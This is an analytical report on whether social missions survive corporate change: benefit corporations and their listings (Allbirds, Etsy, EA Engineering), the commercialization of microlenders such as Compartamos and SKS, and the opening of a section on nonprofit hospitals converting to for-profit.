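Companies also leave for different reasons, which a count of departures would not show. The online marketplace Etsy let its certificate lapse instead of adopting the benefit corporation form, which might be a sign of drift. The soap maker Dr. Bronner's gave up its certificate in 2025 because it thought B Lab was too lenient with multinational companies.

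### Do benefit corporations survive?

Critics have worried that benefit corporations' extra duties would make them more likely to fail. Staples and Sharma tested this on companies founded in California in 2012 and 2013, the first two years the state allowed benefit corporations. They compared 99 new benefit corporations with a random sample of 138 ordinary companies. By 2025, 18.2% of the benefit corporations and 24.6% of the ordinary companies were still active.

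Benefit corporations did 6.5 percentage points worse, but the difference is not statistically significant (the 95% confidence interval runs from 16.9 points worse to 4 points better). Staples and Sharma conclude that a social mission does not materially affect a startup's chances, which is too strong a conclusion for such a small sample. The data rule out a very large disadvantage, but not a smaller one that would still matter to a founder.

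They also measured only whether a company was still legally active. Such a company may have stopped pursuing its mission years ago, or may do no business at all. Older companies that had converted to the form survived much more often than either group of startups, presumably because they were already established. In any study that mixes converts with new companies, that advantage could easily look like an effect of the form.

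### The case for the form and the case against it

The best argument for the benefit corporation is that it lets a founder announce a purpose, even if no one enforces it, so that investors and employees who share that purpose can choose the company. Chen and Mezzanotti's results support this for investors. The evidence on employees is much weaker. In the Italian research, 76% of benefit companies said their staff were pleased with the change, but that is the employers' opinion. The advantage may also shrink if the form becomes less fashionable. About 700 new PBCs registered in Delaware in 2020, but only about 400 in 2023.

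Supporters also argue that benefit corporation status gives directors legal protection when they give up profit for the public benefit. *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2024–2025* (Grunin Center, New York University, 2025) discusses a 2024 Delaware case, *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*. A Meta shareholder argued that the company's directors should have considered the harm Meta did to its shareholders' other investments. The court disagreed, because directors of an ordinary company owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that company. Directors who want to consider wider interests are therefore legally safer in a public benefit corporation.

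It is less clear how much directors need this protection. Dorff and colleagues note that courts very rarely overrule directors who act in good faith and have no personal interest in a decision. None of the studies identifies a choice that directors made for the public benefit and would not have dared to make in an ordinary company. The protection also leaves a PBC's directors just as free to favor profit, and they might even use that freedom to benefit themselves. Chen and Mezzanotti cite research finding that public companies in Nevada had weaker governance and invested less after the state gave managers more freedom to pursue goals other than shareholder value.

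The strongest evidence against the form concerns enforcement. Most of the early benefit corporations ignored the reporting duty, which is the easiest part of the law to check. The vaguer duty to balance profit against the public benefit probably didn't constrain them more. Only shareholders can sue over that balance, and Dorff and colleagues found that state officials had done nothing to police the reports. Minnesota's law suggests that weak enforcement is a choice by legislators, not an unavoidable defect of the form.

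Critics also suspect companies of greenwashing, or using the label to look virtuous while behaving like any other company. Dorff and colleagues found some support for this. Companies that sold to consumers made up about a third of the PBCs in their sample but received half the money, as one might expect if investors valued the label mainly for its appeal to shoppers. Chen and Mezzanotti's figures weaken that argument. In their data, 28% of VC-backed PBCs sold consumer products and services, compared with 16.1% of other VC-backed companies. But PBCs were also more common among suppliers to other businesses (16.4% against 10.9%), whose customers are less likely to pay extra for a good cause. Appeal to shoppers is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

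Visible good works are poor evidence against greenwashing because they may cost a company little. The glasses maker Warby Parker promised to donate a pair for every pair it sold, but Dorff and colleagues point out that the donated glasses were much cheaper than the ones it sold. Warby Parker was not a PBC when they wrote, so it had not needed to be one to make the promise.

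## What happens to the mission when a benefit corporation is listed or sold?

A company that lists on a stock exchange, as OpenAI and Anthropic plan to do, acquires shareholders who may care nothing for its public purpose. A company that is sold gets a single new owner with its own plans. Whether the purpose survives depends on what the new owners can change. In a Delaware PBC, they can change almost everything unless the charter makes that harder, and most charters do little to. It is less clear how listed PBCs have acted in practice, because only about 20 had ever traded by the end of 2023, and most of those had listed within the previous four years.

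### The companies that listed

Laureate Education, a for-profit university group, was the first benefit corporation to go public. Laureate Education (2015) announced that it had converted from an ordinary corporation to a Delaware public benefit corporation. With more than a million students at 88 institutions in 28 countries, it was the largest company to have taken that form. It listed in February 2017 and raised $490 million, according to CSRwire's *First Benefit Corporation Goes Public* (2017).

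No other PBC listed until 2020. Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, found 19 that had traded by the end of 2023, all incorporated in Delaware. Three began trading as PBCs in 2020, ten in 2021, five in 2022 and one in 2023, by which time new listings of every kind had collapsed. (With Laureate, the yearly figures add up to 20, so either they or the total of 19 is slightly off.) Nine of the 19 sold new shares in an ordinary public offering, and two listed their existing shares directly. Five merged with a shell company that had listed in order to buy a business. The other three were already on the stock market when they became PBCs.

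One PBC left the market in 2022 and two in 2023, leaving 17. The first was probably Zymergen, a biotechnology company that Ginkgo Bioworks bought in October 2022. The law firm Ropes & Gray, which advised Ginkgo, counted at least 18 listed PBCs in early 2023, matching Dammann's total for the end of 2022. His count stops at the end of 2023. Delaware has no complete public list of PBCs, so finding out how many of the 17 are still PBCs requires reading each company's filings. Shareholders of Allbirds, which makes wool shoes, voted in June 2026 to convert it to an ordinary corporation.

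### What their charters added

By default, a Delaware PBC can drop its status with a board resolution and a simple majority vote of shareholders. The board requirement is a small obstacle, because shareholders can usually replace the directors. Dammann describes how a hostile buyer could exploit this by acquiring a controlling stake, converting the PBC into an ordinary company, ending its sacrifice of profit for the public benefit, and reselling the shares at a gain. A PBC is therefore a more attractive target the more profit it gives up for its mission.

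A charter can make this harder. To find out how many did, Dammann read the charters of all 19 companies. For each of the 17 with available financial data, he also read the charters of 20 ordinary Delaware companies with similar assets and the same number of years on the market.

The most direct protection for the mission is a supermajority clause, which requires more than a simple majority vote to change the public purpose or end PBC status. Only four of the 19 charters had one. Thirteen of the other 15 required a supermajority to change other parts of the charter, so their drafters knew about such clauses but did not use them to protect the mission.

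Nine of the 19 had dual-class shares, which give founders and other insiders more votes per share than the public. These can protect a purpose as long as the insiders believe in it. Eleven companies had at least one of the two devices. Dammann also reports that PBCs used dual-class shares somewhat more often than the matched companies, but this comparison is best ignored because it puts the figure for PBCs at 94%, which can't be reconciled with nine out of 19.

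On other terms, the PBCs looked like everyone else.

| Charter term | Listed PBCs | Matched companies |
|---|---|---|
| Limits directors' personal liability | 100% | 100% |
| Restricts shareholder lawsuits to a chosen court | 82% | 69% |
| Staggers directors' terms, so that only some face election each year | 76% | 77% |
| Requires a supermajority to remove a director | 82% | 82% |
| Stops shareholders from acting in writing between meetings | 88% | 87% |

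None of these differences is statistically significant, although with 17 PBCs only a large one would be. The last three terms protect a board from its shareholders, and a PBC's directors could use that protection to defend the mission. Ordinary companies adopt the same terms just as often, so PBCs probably don't adopt them to protect the mission. No PBC made it easier for shareholders to sue over the public benefit, for example by offering to pay their legal costs.

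Dammann has little evidence on how the PBCs behaved. The nine with environmental, social and governance ratings averaged 0.30, against 0.34 for the matched companies. The ratings date from the year each PBC first traded, so they cannot show what happened afterwards. The PBCs had less debt (12% of assets against 24%) and paid lower dividends. Dammann suggests that they may be keeping money for their social goals, but says this is conjecture. He did not match the companies by industry, so industry differences could explain these results just as well.

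Dammann concludes that commitment varies widely and that listed PBCs are still experimenting. Most of the law firms that took them public had never handled such a listing before. For each earlier deal its lawyers had handled, a company was about nine percentage points more likely to have a supermajority clause or dual-class shares. However, Latham & Watkins worked on seven of the listings and only one other firm worked on more than one, so the result may reflect one firm's habits. Dammann advises legislators to wait before tightening the law, partly because strong commitments have drawbacks. A supermajority clause lets a minority demand favours in return for its votes. Directors whom shareholders cannot easily remove may put their own interests first, and a company tied to a cause that customers no longer care about may fail.

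Those costs are real, but Dammann's view that the evidence "alleviates fears" of greenwashing is too generous. He relies on the fact that 16 of the 19 companies (84%) had a supermajority clause, dual-class shares or certification by B Lab. Only the supermajority clause is aimed at the public purpose, and four companies had one. Founders often want dual-class shares for reasons unrelated to any mission. Certification, as Dammann points out, attests to a company's past record and does not bind it in future.

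### Etsy and its certificate

His example is Etsy, the online marketplace for handmade and vintage goods. It listed in 2015 as a certified B Corp but not a benefit corporation, so its directors had no legal duty to balance a public benefit against profit.

Investors soon worried about slowing growth and high spending, and pressed the company to change. In 2017 Etsy dismissed Chad Dickerson, its chief executive of six years, and eliminated the team that monitored its social and environmental work. According to Dammann, employees were in tears at the change of direction. Etsy then let its certificate lapse, which did not require a shareholder vote.

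To keep its B Corp certificate, Etsy would have had to become a benefit corporation, which in 2017 still required approval from holders of two-thirds of a Delaware company's shares. Its managers would have had to win those votes from investors who were already complaining about costs.

PBC status would have forced Etsy to hold a public vote before formally giving up its purpose, but it might not have changed much else. A PBC's directors can also dismiss a chief executive and close a department, and they could have defended both decisions as a reasonable balance between profit and purpose. The closure of the monitoring team is better evidence of drift than the lapse of the certificate, because it changed what Etsy did. But it does not show whether Etsy's sellers or the environment ended up worse off, and the investors may have been right that spending was too high.

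### What a shareholder vote can undo

Dammann wrote that it remained to be seen whether supermajority clauses, or founders with extra votes, would protect a public purpose in practice. Allbirds had a supermajority clause and dual-class shares. Allbirds' *Schedule 14A Proxy Statement* (2026) explains that removing the company's stated purpose, environmental conservation, required two-thirds of all shareholder votes, so not voting counted as voting against. Class B shares had ten votes each and ordinary Class A shares had one, so Class B made up 29% of the shares but about 80% of the votes. Class B holders could therefore end the purpose alone or block any attempt to end it.

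By 2026 Allbirds was losing money on shoes, and it agreed to sell its brand and footwear business to a brand management company. *From wool sneakers to GPUs* (Wahba, 2026), which described the deal as a sale of the whole company, reported a price of $39 million, about 1% of Allbirds' peak market value in 2021. The listed company would continue, and planned to buy the specialized chips used for AI and lease them to other companies, with up to $50 million of new financing. The board told shareholders that this business would be "less focused on" environmental conservation. It had also considered how PBC status might affect the company's ability to raise money. The share price rose about 600% on the day Allbirds announced the AI plan, but the request to drop the purpose came out at the same time, so the rise does not show what investors thought of the PBC form.

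Allbirds' *Form 8-K Current Report* (2026) records that shareholders approved the change on 3 June 2026 by 26.9 million votes to 28,038. The votes in favor were about 85% of all the votes shareholders held and 99.9% of those cast for or against.

Such a vote ends the directors' duty to balance profit against the public benefit, the regular report to shareholders, and the shareholders' right to sue over the balance. Shareholders who bought in because of the environmental purpose could vote against the change, but they had no right to make the company buy them out at a fair price.

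The charter also protected the wording of the company's purpose better than the business that served it. Deleting the purpose needed a two-thirds vote, while selling the shoe business needed only a majority. The buyer acquired the brand and the designs, but the PBC duties belonged to the seller. The old charter therefore does not bind the buyer, which now decides how much care to take over the environmental effects of Allbirds shoes.

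Allbirds is weak evidence that a stock market listing causes mission drift, because its business was failing and it might have closed if it had refused to sell. But the case does show that a two-thirds vote requirement and dual-class shares together are not enough to hold a company to its purpose. They protect the purpose only if voting shareholders want to keep it, and at Allbirds hardly any did.

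Shareholders can also defeat a company's purpose without amending the charter, by electing directors who favor profit. Staggered terms only delay this, because it takes more than one annual election to replace most of the board. A company that changes course this way keeps its PBC status and never has to hold a vote on its mission.

### When a buyer takes the whole company

A supermajority clause does not protect a company's purpose from a buyer who acquires every share, because that buyer can meet any voting threshold alone. The purpose then survives only if the directors choose a sympathetic buyer or bind the buyer by contract, as Ben & Jerry's tried to do when it sold itself to Unilever.

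The law gives PBC directors more freedom to choose a buyer than directors of an ordinary Delaware company, who generally have to get the best short-term value for shareholders when they sell control. Ropes & Gray explains that PBC directors must apply the same balance to a sale as to any other decision. They could therefore prefer a lower offer from a buyer who would look after the mission. If the buyer is paying with its own shares, they could also examine its purpose and culture before accepting the shares.

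Shareholders can still reject the lower offer, since they normally have to approve a merger, and the intended beneficiaries cannot challenge a sale that harms them. As of early 2023, no Delaware court had ruled on how directors' duty to balance interests applies when a PBC is for sale. It was also unsettled whether that duty continues after directors sign a merger agreement, which matters if a second bidder then offers more money or better protection for the mission. Ropes & Gray expects buyers to resist any clause that would let directors back out of a deal to protect the mission. Directors are allowed to accept less money for the mission, but that does not show that any board has done so.

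### A company without outside shareholders

One company that became a PBC and remained one had first removed its outside shareholders. Kurland (2022), in *Mission alignment in the hybrid organization*, studied EA Engineering, a Maryland environmental consultancy with about 600 employees and more than $175 million in annual revenue. A freshwater biologist founded it in 1973 to meet demand created by the US Clean Water Act. EA listed in 1986 and left the stock market in 2001, leaving the founder with 51% and an architecture and engineering firm with the rest. Employees began to acquire a stake in 2005 through a retirement plan that holds company shares. In 2014 EA used its savings and borrowed money to buy out the engineering firm, and became both a PBC and wholly employee-owned.

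EA's new charter committed it to reducing environmental risks and improving air, water and soil by "focusing exclusively on the delivery of professional environmental services". This is a narrower promise than most companies make, and EA would have to amend its charter before it could change its business the way Allbirds did. Managers also looked for ways to build the purpose into daily work. One proposal was to give each full-time employee up to eight paid hours a year for volunteering related to the mission. Kurland argues that activities like this help prevent drift even though they earn nothing, because they support the company's main work and remind employees of its purpose.

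Kurland's study is unusually detailed, drawing on more than 1,200 emails, 233 company documents and several rounds of interviews between 2015 and 2018. But the interviewees were people the chief executive identified as important to the change, and he and his colleagues commented on the full manuscript. Because the study relies so heavily on the people who led the change, it is likely to present the change favorably.

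EA also faced an easier test than Etsy or Allbirds. It had left the stock market 13 years before it became a PBC, so it never faced pressure from public investors as a PBC. Its clients pay it to do environmental work, so profit and purpose conflict less often than at a shoe company. Employee ownership probably protects EA from impatient outside investors more than the PBC form does. But the employees' retirement savings depend on the value of the company's shares, so a generous offer for EA would give them the same reason to sell as any other shareholder.

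## Did microfinance lenders leave the poor behind when they became commercial?

Microfinance lenders make small loans to people whom ordinary banks turn away, and many began as charities before investors took a stake. Most of those that became commercial seem to have kept lending to poor people. The evidence is clearer that conversion changed who gained from the interest borrowers paid. The best-documented case is Compartamos, the largest microlender in Mexico, whose owners earned about 100% a year on their investment from lending to poor women.

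### From charity to stock exchange

Compartamos began in 1990 as a nonprofit. A Catholic social action group set it up after Mother Teresa visited Mexico, according to the Center for Global Development's *NYT Microcredit Story Raises a Tough Question* (2008). The fullest account of what followed is Richard Rosenberg's case study for CGAP (2007), which had been one of the lender's donors. Between 1990 and 2000 the nonprofit received $4.3 million in grants and very cheap loans. By 2000 it had about 60,000 borrowers, mainly rural women, and it moved its lending into a for-profit finance company to raise commercial money. That year the American aid agency USAID gave $2 million to ACCION, a nonprofit that supports microlenders, for its work with Compartamos. The finance company became a bank in 2006 and ended that year with 616,000 borrowers.

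Organizations with a public purpose still owned about two-thirds of it.

| Owner before the 2007 share sale | Stake |
|---|---|
| The Compartamos nonprofit | 39.2% |
| ACCION's investment fund | 18.1% |
| International Finance Corporation (IFC), part of the World Bank | 10.6% |
| Directors and managers | 23.7% |
| Other private Mexican investors | 8.5% |

These owners had paid about $6 million for their shares between 1998 and 2000. In April 2007 they sold roughly 30% of the shares on the stock market for about $450 million, so their investment had doubled in value every year for eight years. Most of the buyers were international funds with no social aim. The bank issued no new shares, so the sale gave it no money to lend.

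The price was high partly because foreign funds had few Mexican shares to choose from and because the new banking licence would let Compartamos take cheap deposits. But Rosenberg thought the main reason was the bank's profits, which came from its borrowers. In 2005 Compartamos earned interest of 86% a year on its loans, compared with a median of 31% for microlenders worldwide. With value-added tax, its borrowers paid about 100%.

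A rate of 86% looks like pure profiteering, but most of it went on costs.

| Where the income went in 2005 | Pesos per 100 pesos on loan |
|---|---|
| Running costs | 36.4 |
| Interest on borrowed money | 13.6 |
| Bad loans | 3.4 |
| Taxes | 11.3 |
| Profit | 23.6 |

Compartamos's running costs were high because its loans were tiny. A loan officer takes about as long to arrange a loan of $100 as one of $1,000, so the cost is a much larger share of the smaller loan. According to CGAP, Compartamos had 197 borrowers per employee, against a median of 127 for microlenders worldwide, and it spent less per borrower than most of them after allowing for Mexican incomes. These figures do not support Jonathan Lewis, who runs a fund that lends to microlenders and who took the high running costs as a sign of poor management in the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

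Rosenberg calculated that if Compartamos had earned a return on equity of 15%, which was normal for Mexican banks, its interest rate would have fallen only from 86% to 68%. He seems to have left the tax on profits unchanged, and allowing for lower tax would bring the rate down to about 61%, still twice the world median. On the average loan of $440, the difference between 86% and 68% is about $79 a year for each borrower.

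### Exploitation or growth?

Muhammad Yunus, who founded Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, rejected all of this. Lenders in Bangladesh charged 20% to 30% interest, and he told the American broadcaster PBS that there was "no justification whatsoever to charge hundred percent". But Bangladesh is a weak comparison. The Center for Global Development points out that skilled staff in Latin America cost more relative to the size of the loans, and that Pro Mujer, a microlender widely admired for its social commitment, charged almost as much as Compartamos.

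Critics had a better argument about the profit margin. Compartamos faced little direct competition where it lent. It had raised its interest rate above 100% in 1995, when the peso collapsed and sent inflation soaring. When inflation fell, its managers discussed lowering the rate but decided to keep it. Poor women who had no similar lender to turn to then paid more than their loans cost to provide. Lewis (2007), in *What Would Leland Stanford Do?*, asked why today's borrower should pay unnecessarily high interest so that tomorrow's borrower could have the same opportunity.

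Chuck Waterfield, another prominent critic, later founded MicroFinance Transparency, a group that publishes the prices of microloans. The group's *What do IPOs bring to microfinance* argues that Compartamos's IPO mainly let the original investors cash out, and that the company could have grown by borrowing more.

Compartamos and ACCION replied that high profits had let the lender reach far more people than a charity could. The number of borrowers grew by 24% a year between 1996 and 2000, and by 46% a year over the next six years. By the end of 2006, the grants Compartamos had received totaled about $10 per current borrower. Compartamos could also point out that its clients kept returning and repaying, and that the moneylenders and shops they would otherwise have used often charged more. It did not claim to serve the very poorest. According to the Star Tribune, it thought state benefits would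 help them more than loans would.

The growth argument supports the change to a company in 2000 much more strongly than the share sale in 2007, which raised no money for the bank. Even for 2000, the evidence is a before-and-after comparison, and some of the faster growth may have come from a market that was expanding anyway. Finsol, a commercial rival using similar methods in the same rural areas, already had 175,000 clients by 2007.

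ACCION also argued that the proceeds of the sale came from financial markets, not from poor clients. Rosenberg agreed, but replied that investors had paid so much because the lender had charged its clients so much. If profits had been two-thirds lower, he would have expected the share price to be about two-thirds lower.

### CGAP's three questions

CGAP had reasons to defend Compartamos, because it had given the nonprofit $2 million and had long urged microlenders to charge enough to cover their costs. But Rosenberg's verdict was more critical than one might expect from a donor.

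He asked whether the profits and interest rates were defensible for a company with a social aim. He thought they were defensible while Compartamos was a nonprofit, because the money it overcharged its existing clients could only be used for other poor Mexicans. After 2000, private investors owned about a third of the company, so about a third of the profit belonged to them. They benefited even without dividends, because retained profits raised the value of their shares.

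Rosenberg also doubted that Compartamos had needed such profits to grow. Public and socially minded investors had been competing since 2000 to fund a small number of well-run microlenders. Compartamos could have sold them new shares, and it could have borrowed more, since its debts were only 1.35 times its equity. Selling new shares would have reduced the existing owners' stakes, but Compartamos also had a reason besides money for refusing. It wanted to convince Mexican banks that lending to the poor was a real business and not a charity. Still, Rosenberg seriously doubted that it had given enough weight to its borrowers. He could not tell how far its decisions differed from those of a company that maximized profit, and he admitted that he had not seen how it made those decisions.

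He also concluded that aid money had mostly not enriched private investors. Nearly all the grants had gone to nonprofits and stayed there, and the private investors had bought their shares with their own money. About five-eighths of the proceeds went to organizations with a public purpose. The Compartamos nonprofit received more than $100 million, which it planned to spend mainly on health and nutrition for poor Mexicans. ACCION received about $135 million and the IFC $40 million. Private individuals received more than $150 million and kept shares worth about $300 million.

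This answer is fair as accounting, but grants had paid for the years when the business was most likely to fail. The finance company recognized this by paying the nonprofit a premium for its loans. Nobody in 1998 could have known how valuable the business would become, so it is hard to say whether the premium was large enough.

Finally, Rosenberg expected the share sale to make it harder to balance social and commercial aims. The new shareholders had paid a price that valued the bank at 27 times its annual profit, compared with an average of about 19 times on the Mexican stock exchange, and would make a decent return only if profits rose further. The owners with a public purpose now held slightly less than half the shares, though they could still win most votes if they acted together. But Rosenberg thought the conflict of interest dated from 2000, when the company first took private investors,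 and that the sale had only made it obvious.

### Why the nonprofit's stake did not keep rates down

Before the sale, the nonprofit, ACCION and the IFC together had enough votes to make Compartamos lower its rates. They did not do so, which troubled Rosenberg more than almost anything else in the company's history. He could not explain why they hadn't, but there are several likely reasons.

The nonprofit shared the managers' goal. Since its early days, Compartamos had aimed to bring credit to a million poor Mexican women as quickly as possible, and high interest rates paid for new branches. The owners could sincerely believe they were serving the mission by not lowering the rates. A charity uses its votes to protect the mission as its leaders understand it, and at Compartamos those leaders seem to have cared more about the number of borrowers than about what each one paid.

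The nonprofit was also entitled to 39% of the bank's profit, which it could spend on health care for people poorer than the bank's clients. Lower interest rates would have left more money with the borrowers and less for the nonprofit's other work. But poor borrowers were paying for that charity, and private investors collected almost as much of the profit as the nonprofit did.

Nobody represented the borrowers. *To whom should we be fair?* (Ashta and Hudon, 2009) describes a chain in which taxpayers funded aid agencies, the agencies funded nonprofits, and the nonprofits invested in a company. Each was supposed to act for the one before it, but donors lost most of their influence once they had handed over the money. CGAP could have attached conditions to its 1996 grant but did not. Rosenberg writes that CGAP never gave much thought to whether rates and profits might be so high ten years later,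 and relied on the founders' motives and future competition to keep them reasonable. He also thought a cap on interest rates would probably have been impractical.

Ashta and Hudon conclude that Compartamos could have met its goals without sacrificing its existing borrowers. In their analysis, shareholders gained the most, and staff and future borrowers gained less. The share sale helped future borrowers even less than the high interest rates had, because it raised no capital for the lender.

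### Did the loans help the people who took them?

The growth defence assumes that the loans were good for borrowers. Angelucci, Karlan and Zinman tested this in *Microcredit Impacts* (2015) with a randomized trial, when Compartamos was about to enter part of the northern state of Sonora. They divided the area into 250 neighbourhoods and towns and randomly chose half, where Compartamos offered loans and promoted them door to door from 2009. It stayed out of the other half until the study ended. Violence made 12 places too dangerous to visit, which left 238.

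An average of 27 months after lending began, an independent firm surveyed 16,560 women who ran a business, wanted to start one or would consider a loan. The surveyors did not know about the experiment. Compartamos helped pay for the study, but the researchers kept control of the analysis. The loans cost about 110% a year, lasted 16 weeks and required each member of a group of 10 to 50 women to guarantee the others' loans.

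The researchers looked at 37 outcomes and found no evidence that the loans transformed borrowers' lives. Businesses in areas with the loans had higher sales and expenses, but not higher profits. Household income did not change measurably. Women gained a little more say in family decisions, and there were signs that families less often had to sell possessions to pay their debts. Because a minority can be ruined by debt even when the average looks fine, the researchers also looked for harm among the women who were doing worst, and found little evidence of it.

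These results are less precise than the size of the survey suggests. The researchers compared all the women in places where Compartamos offered loans with all the women in the other places, whether or not they had borrowed. About 19% of the first group borrowed from Compartamos, but so did 6% of the second, often by giving a relative's address. The difference is only 13 percentage points, so any effect on borrowers appears in the comparison at about an eighth of its real size. The trial makes very large average benefits or harms unlikely, but it does not rule out moderate ones.

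More than half of the households without access to Compartamos had borrowed from someone in the previous two years. The trial therefore measures the effect of an additional lender, which may be smaller than the effect of the first. With that caveat, the results weaken both sides' arguments. They don't support the idea that loans at 110% generally trap women in debt. But if a loan doesn't raise a family's income, reaching another million families achieves less than Compartamos's defenders supposed, and is a weaker justification for overcharging existing borrowers.

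The trial compared expensive loans with no Compartamos loans, not with cheaper ones, so it cannot show whether the price was fair. *Long-Run Price Elasticities of Demand for Credit* (Karlan and Zinman, 2019) reports a separate experiment in which Compartamos randomly varied its interest rates across 80 regions of Mexico. Where rates were lower, people borrowed so much more that the lender's profits were unchanged, so Compartamos could apparently have charged somewhat less without hurting its owners. The experiment took place after the share sale, so it does not prove that the same was true before 2007, when the bank had fewer competitors.

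### Rates, reach and profits since the sale

In late 2010 a Compartamos insider defended the bank's record in CGAP's *Are We Drifting Yet?*. Three and a half years after the sale, the bank had almost three times as many borrowers, 98% of them women. Its average interest rate had fallen to 68% before tax, its return on equity had also fallen, and its average loan in pesos had hardly changed. These figures contradict the prediction that commercial shareholders would quickly raise rates and push out poor clients.

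The trend has continued, but more slowly. The bank now belongs to Gentera, a listed group, and its latest full-year figures come from Gentera (2026).

| Compartamos in Mexico | 2006 | 2010 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 616,000 | 1.75 million | 3.5 million |
| Interest rate before tax | 86% (in 2005) | 68% | about 63% |
| Return on equity | 57% | 41% | 32% |

The 2025 rate is an estimate based on dividing the bank's interest income by its average loans outstanding. It is slightly too high because the income includes some interest on investments. The trial's figure of about 110% is not comparable with the other rates because it appears to count interest on interest. Advertised rates were also still high in 2024, when Compartamos Banco (2024) offered individual business loans at 57.6% a year, or 76.9% including all charges except tax.

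It is not clear why rates fell. They were already falling before the sale, and Ashta and Hudon think the controversy forced the managers to cut them further. Competition probably helped. According to the insider's account, the number of people borrowing from Mexican microlenders rose from barely a million to more than 3.8 million between 2007 and 2010. Rosenberg had expected competition to bring profits down to normal eventually, but in 2025 the bank's return on equity was still more than twice the 15% he had treated as normal for Mexican banks.

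The old justification for high profits has also weakened. In 2006 the company paid out only about a quarter of its profit and used the rest to expand. In April 2026 Gentera's shareholders approved a dividend of 40% of the group's 2025 profit, according to Gentera (2026). The group, which also lends in Peru, made a record profit of 8.5 billion pesos in 2025. It has continued to grow, and Quartr's *Gentera Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026) reports that 6.87 million people use its services.

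### What a larger loan means

The average borrower at the Mexican bank owed $391 in 2010, or a little under 5,000 pesos, and 17,701 pesos by the end of 2025. Prices in Mexico roughly doubled over those years, so the average loan almost doubled in real terms. The insider's claim that loans had not grown was reasonable in 2010 but is now out of date.

The increase may mean that the bank has sought better-off customers, whose larger loans are more profitable, or only that its existing clients have prospered and borrowed more. The Sonora trial gives some reason to doubt that the loans made Compartamos's clients prosper, although their incomes may have risen for other reasons.

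Average loan size sometimes rises because the lender has changed its rules. The average Compartamos loan rose from $127 in 1999 to $440 in 2006, and some critics took this as proof that the company had abandoned poorer women. Rosenberg explained that Compartamos had raised its limit on first loans after deciding it was needlessly low. Almost all new clients immediately chose the largest loan on offer, so the limit, not clients' demand, had kept earlier loans small. He thought branch location was a better guide to clients' poverty, and said he would suspect serious drift if Compartamos had begun opening branches in richer neighbourhoods.

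### Evidence from many lenders

Studies of many lenders have found some signs of drift, but no general retreat from the poor. Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch (2007), in *Financial Performance and Outreach*, examined 124 lenders in 49 countries. Among those that lent to individuals, the larger ones tended to serve better-off clients. This was less true of those that lent to groups, as Compartamos mostly did. Group lending may protect the mission a little because better-off customers are less willing to attend weekly meetings and guarantee their neighbours' debts.

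*Microfinance Meets the Market* (2009), by the same three economists, compared types of lender in a larger sample of 346. Commercial microfinance banks made much larger loans than nonprofits, and a smaller share of their borrowers were women. The nonprofits charged higher interest because small loans cost more to provide per dollar lent. A high interest rate is therefore weak evidence that a lender has become commercial. Compartamos was unusual in combining tiny loans with very large profits. These comparisons are also subject to a selection effect, since the banks may have served better-off customers from the start.

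*Microfinance Mission Drift?* (Mersland and Strøm, 2010) followed lenders over time, which is a better test. Over 11 years in which the industry became more commercial, its average loan size did not grow, and lenders did not shift towards cities or individual loans. But when a lender's profit per client or its costs rose, its average loan tended to rise too. An efficient lender can therefore afford to keep making small loans, while one with high costs may have to choose between larger loans and higher interest rates. Their earlier study, *Performance and Governance in Microfinance Institutions* (2009), found no difference in reach between nonprofits and shareholder-owned companies.

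Studies of lenders before and after conversion address the question more directly, and are less reassuring. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Lewis cites research by Women's World Banking, a network of microlenders, which found that commercial lenders were helping fewer poor women. But a falling share of women does not necessarily mean that fewer women get loans. If a lender has 100,000 clients, 90% of them women, and grows after converting to 200,000 clients, 60% of them women, the share of women falls by a third but their number rises from 90,000 to 120,000. Whether that is drift depends on whether the lender promised to serve mainly women or as many women as possible, and on whether it turned any women away to make room for the new clients.

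### SKS and the crisis in Andhra Pradesh

Rosenberg had warned in 2007 that Compartamos's profits might provoke politicians elsewhere into acting against microlenders. The worst such reaction came three years later in India, after another share sale, by SKS. SKS had started as a nonprofit in the late 1990s and become a company in 2005. By 2010 it was India's largest microlender, with millions of borrowers. Yunus criticized its plan to sell shares, as Devex's *The truth on microfinance initial public offerings IPO interest rates and profits* (2010) recounts, but SKS went ahead in August 2010 and raised about $350 million. Unlike Compartamos, it issued some new shares, so part of the money went to the business. A CGAP paper published that September said the sale proved microlenders could raise money on the stock market.

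In October the state government of Andhra Pradesh, where SKS and several of its rivals did much of their lending, issued an emergency order that made microlenders register with the state and restricted how they could collect repayments. Newspapers had linked dozens of suicides to pressure from debt collectors. Some politicians urged borrowers to stop paying, and most borrowers did. SKS's share price collapsed, and its founder, Vikram Akula, left in 2011. The Associated Press reported in 2012 that an investigation commissioned by SKS had connected its employees to several of the deaths, which the company disputed.

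SKS illustrates a kind of drift that loan sizes and client numbers would not reveal. It still lent small sums to poor women, and to far more of them than before. But lenders competing for growth were accused of giving the same women several loans at once and then using their neighbours to force them to repay. A lender that wants to show investors rapid growth has a reason to behave this way. The share sale itself can hardly have caused the crisis, though, which came only about two months later. Lending in Andhra Pradesh had been growing quickly for years, and rivals that were not listed on any stock exchange faced the same accusations. The state government was also not a neutral judge, since it supported a competing system of loans to women's groups.

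The order also hurt poor people who had nothing to do with the dispute. Breza and Kinnan (2021), in *Measuring the Equilibrium Impacts of Credit*, studied districts in other Indian states, where some lenders had to cut lending because of their losses in Andhra Pradesh. In the districts that lost the most credit, daily wages for casual labour fell and households spent less. Microloans had apparently supported local businesses and the people who worked for them, including many who had never borrowed.

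## What changed when nonprofit hospitals and insurers became for-profit?

Hospitals that became for-profit usually made more money afterwards, but researchers disagree about whether their patients suffered. The answer depends partly on the decade and on which patients a study counts. The evidence is richer than for microfinance, because hundreds of American hospitals have converted and they report detailed data on their finances, staff and patients. According to Cutler and Jill Horwitz, about 330 of roughly 5,000 nonprofit hospitals became for-profit between 1970 and 1995. Hiebert-White (1997), in *Hospital Conversions*, counts 34 conversions in 1994 and 59 in 1995, compared with an average of nine a year over the previous decade.

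### Deaths and quality of care

The most alarming result comes from Picone and colleagues, who followed elderly patients admitted to hospital between 1984 and 1995. Patients admitted one to two years after a hospital became for-profit were 9 percentage points more likely to die within a year than those admitted at least five years before the change. The estimate adjusts for national trends and for patients' age, illnesses and disabilities. The increase is large, given that 27% of all patients in the study died within a year. Among patients admitted three or more years after the change, the increase had disappeared.

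The estimate is also imprecise, because only about 200 of the 73,503 admissions were to converted hospitals in those two years. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 17 points. In a second version of the analysis, which adjusted for differences between areas instead of between hospitals, the estimated increase was 12 points, of which 5 persisted after the third year.

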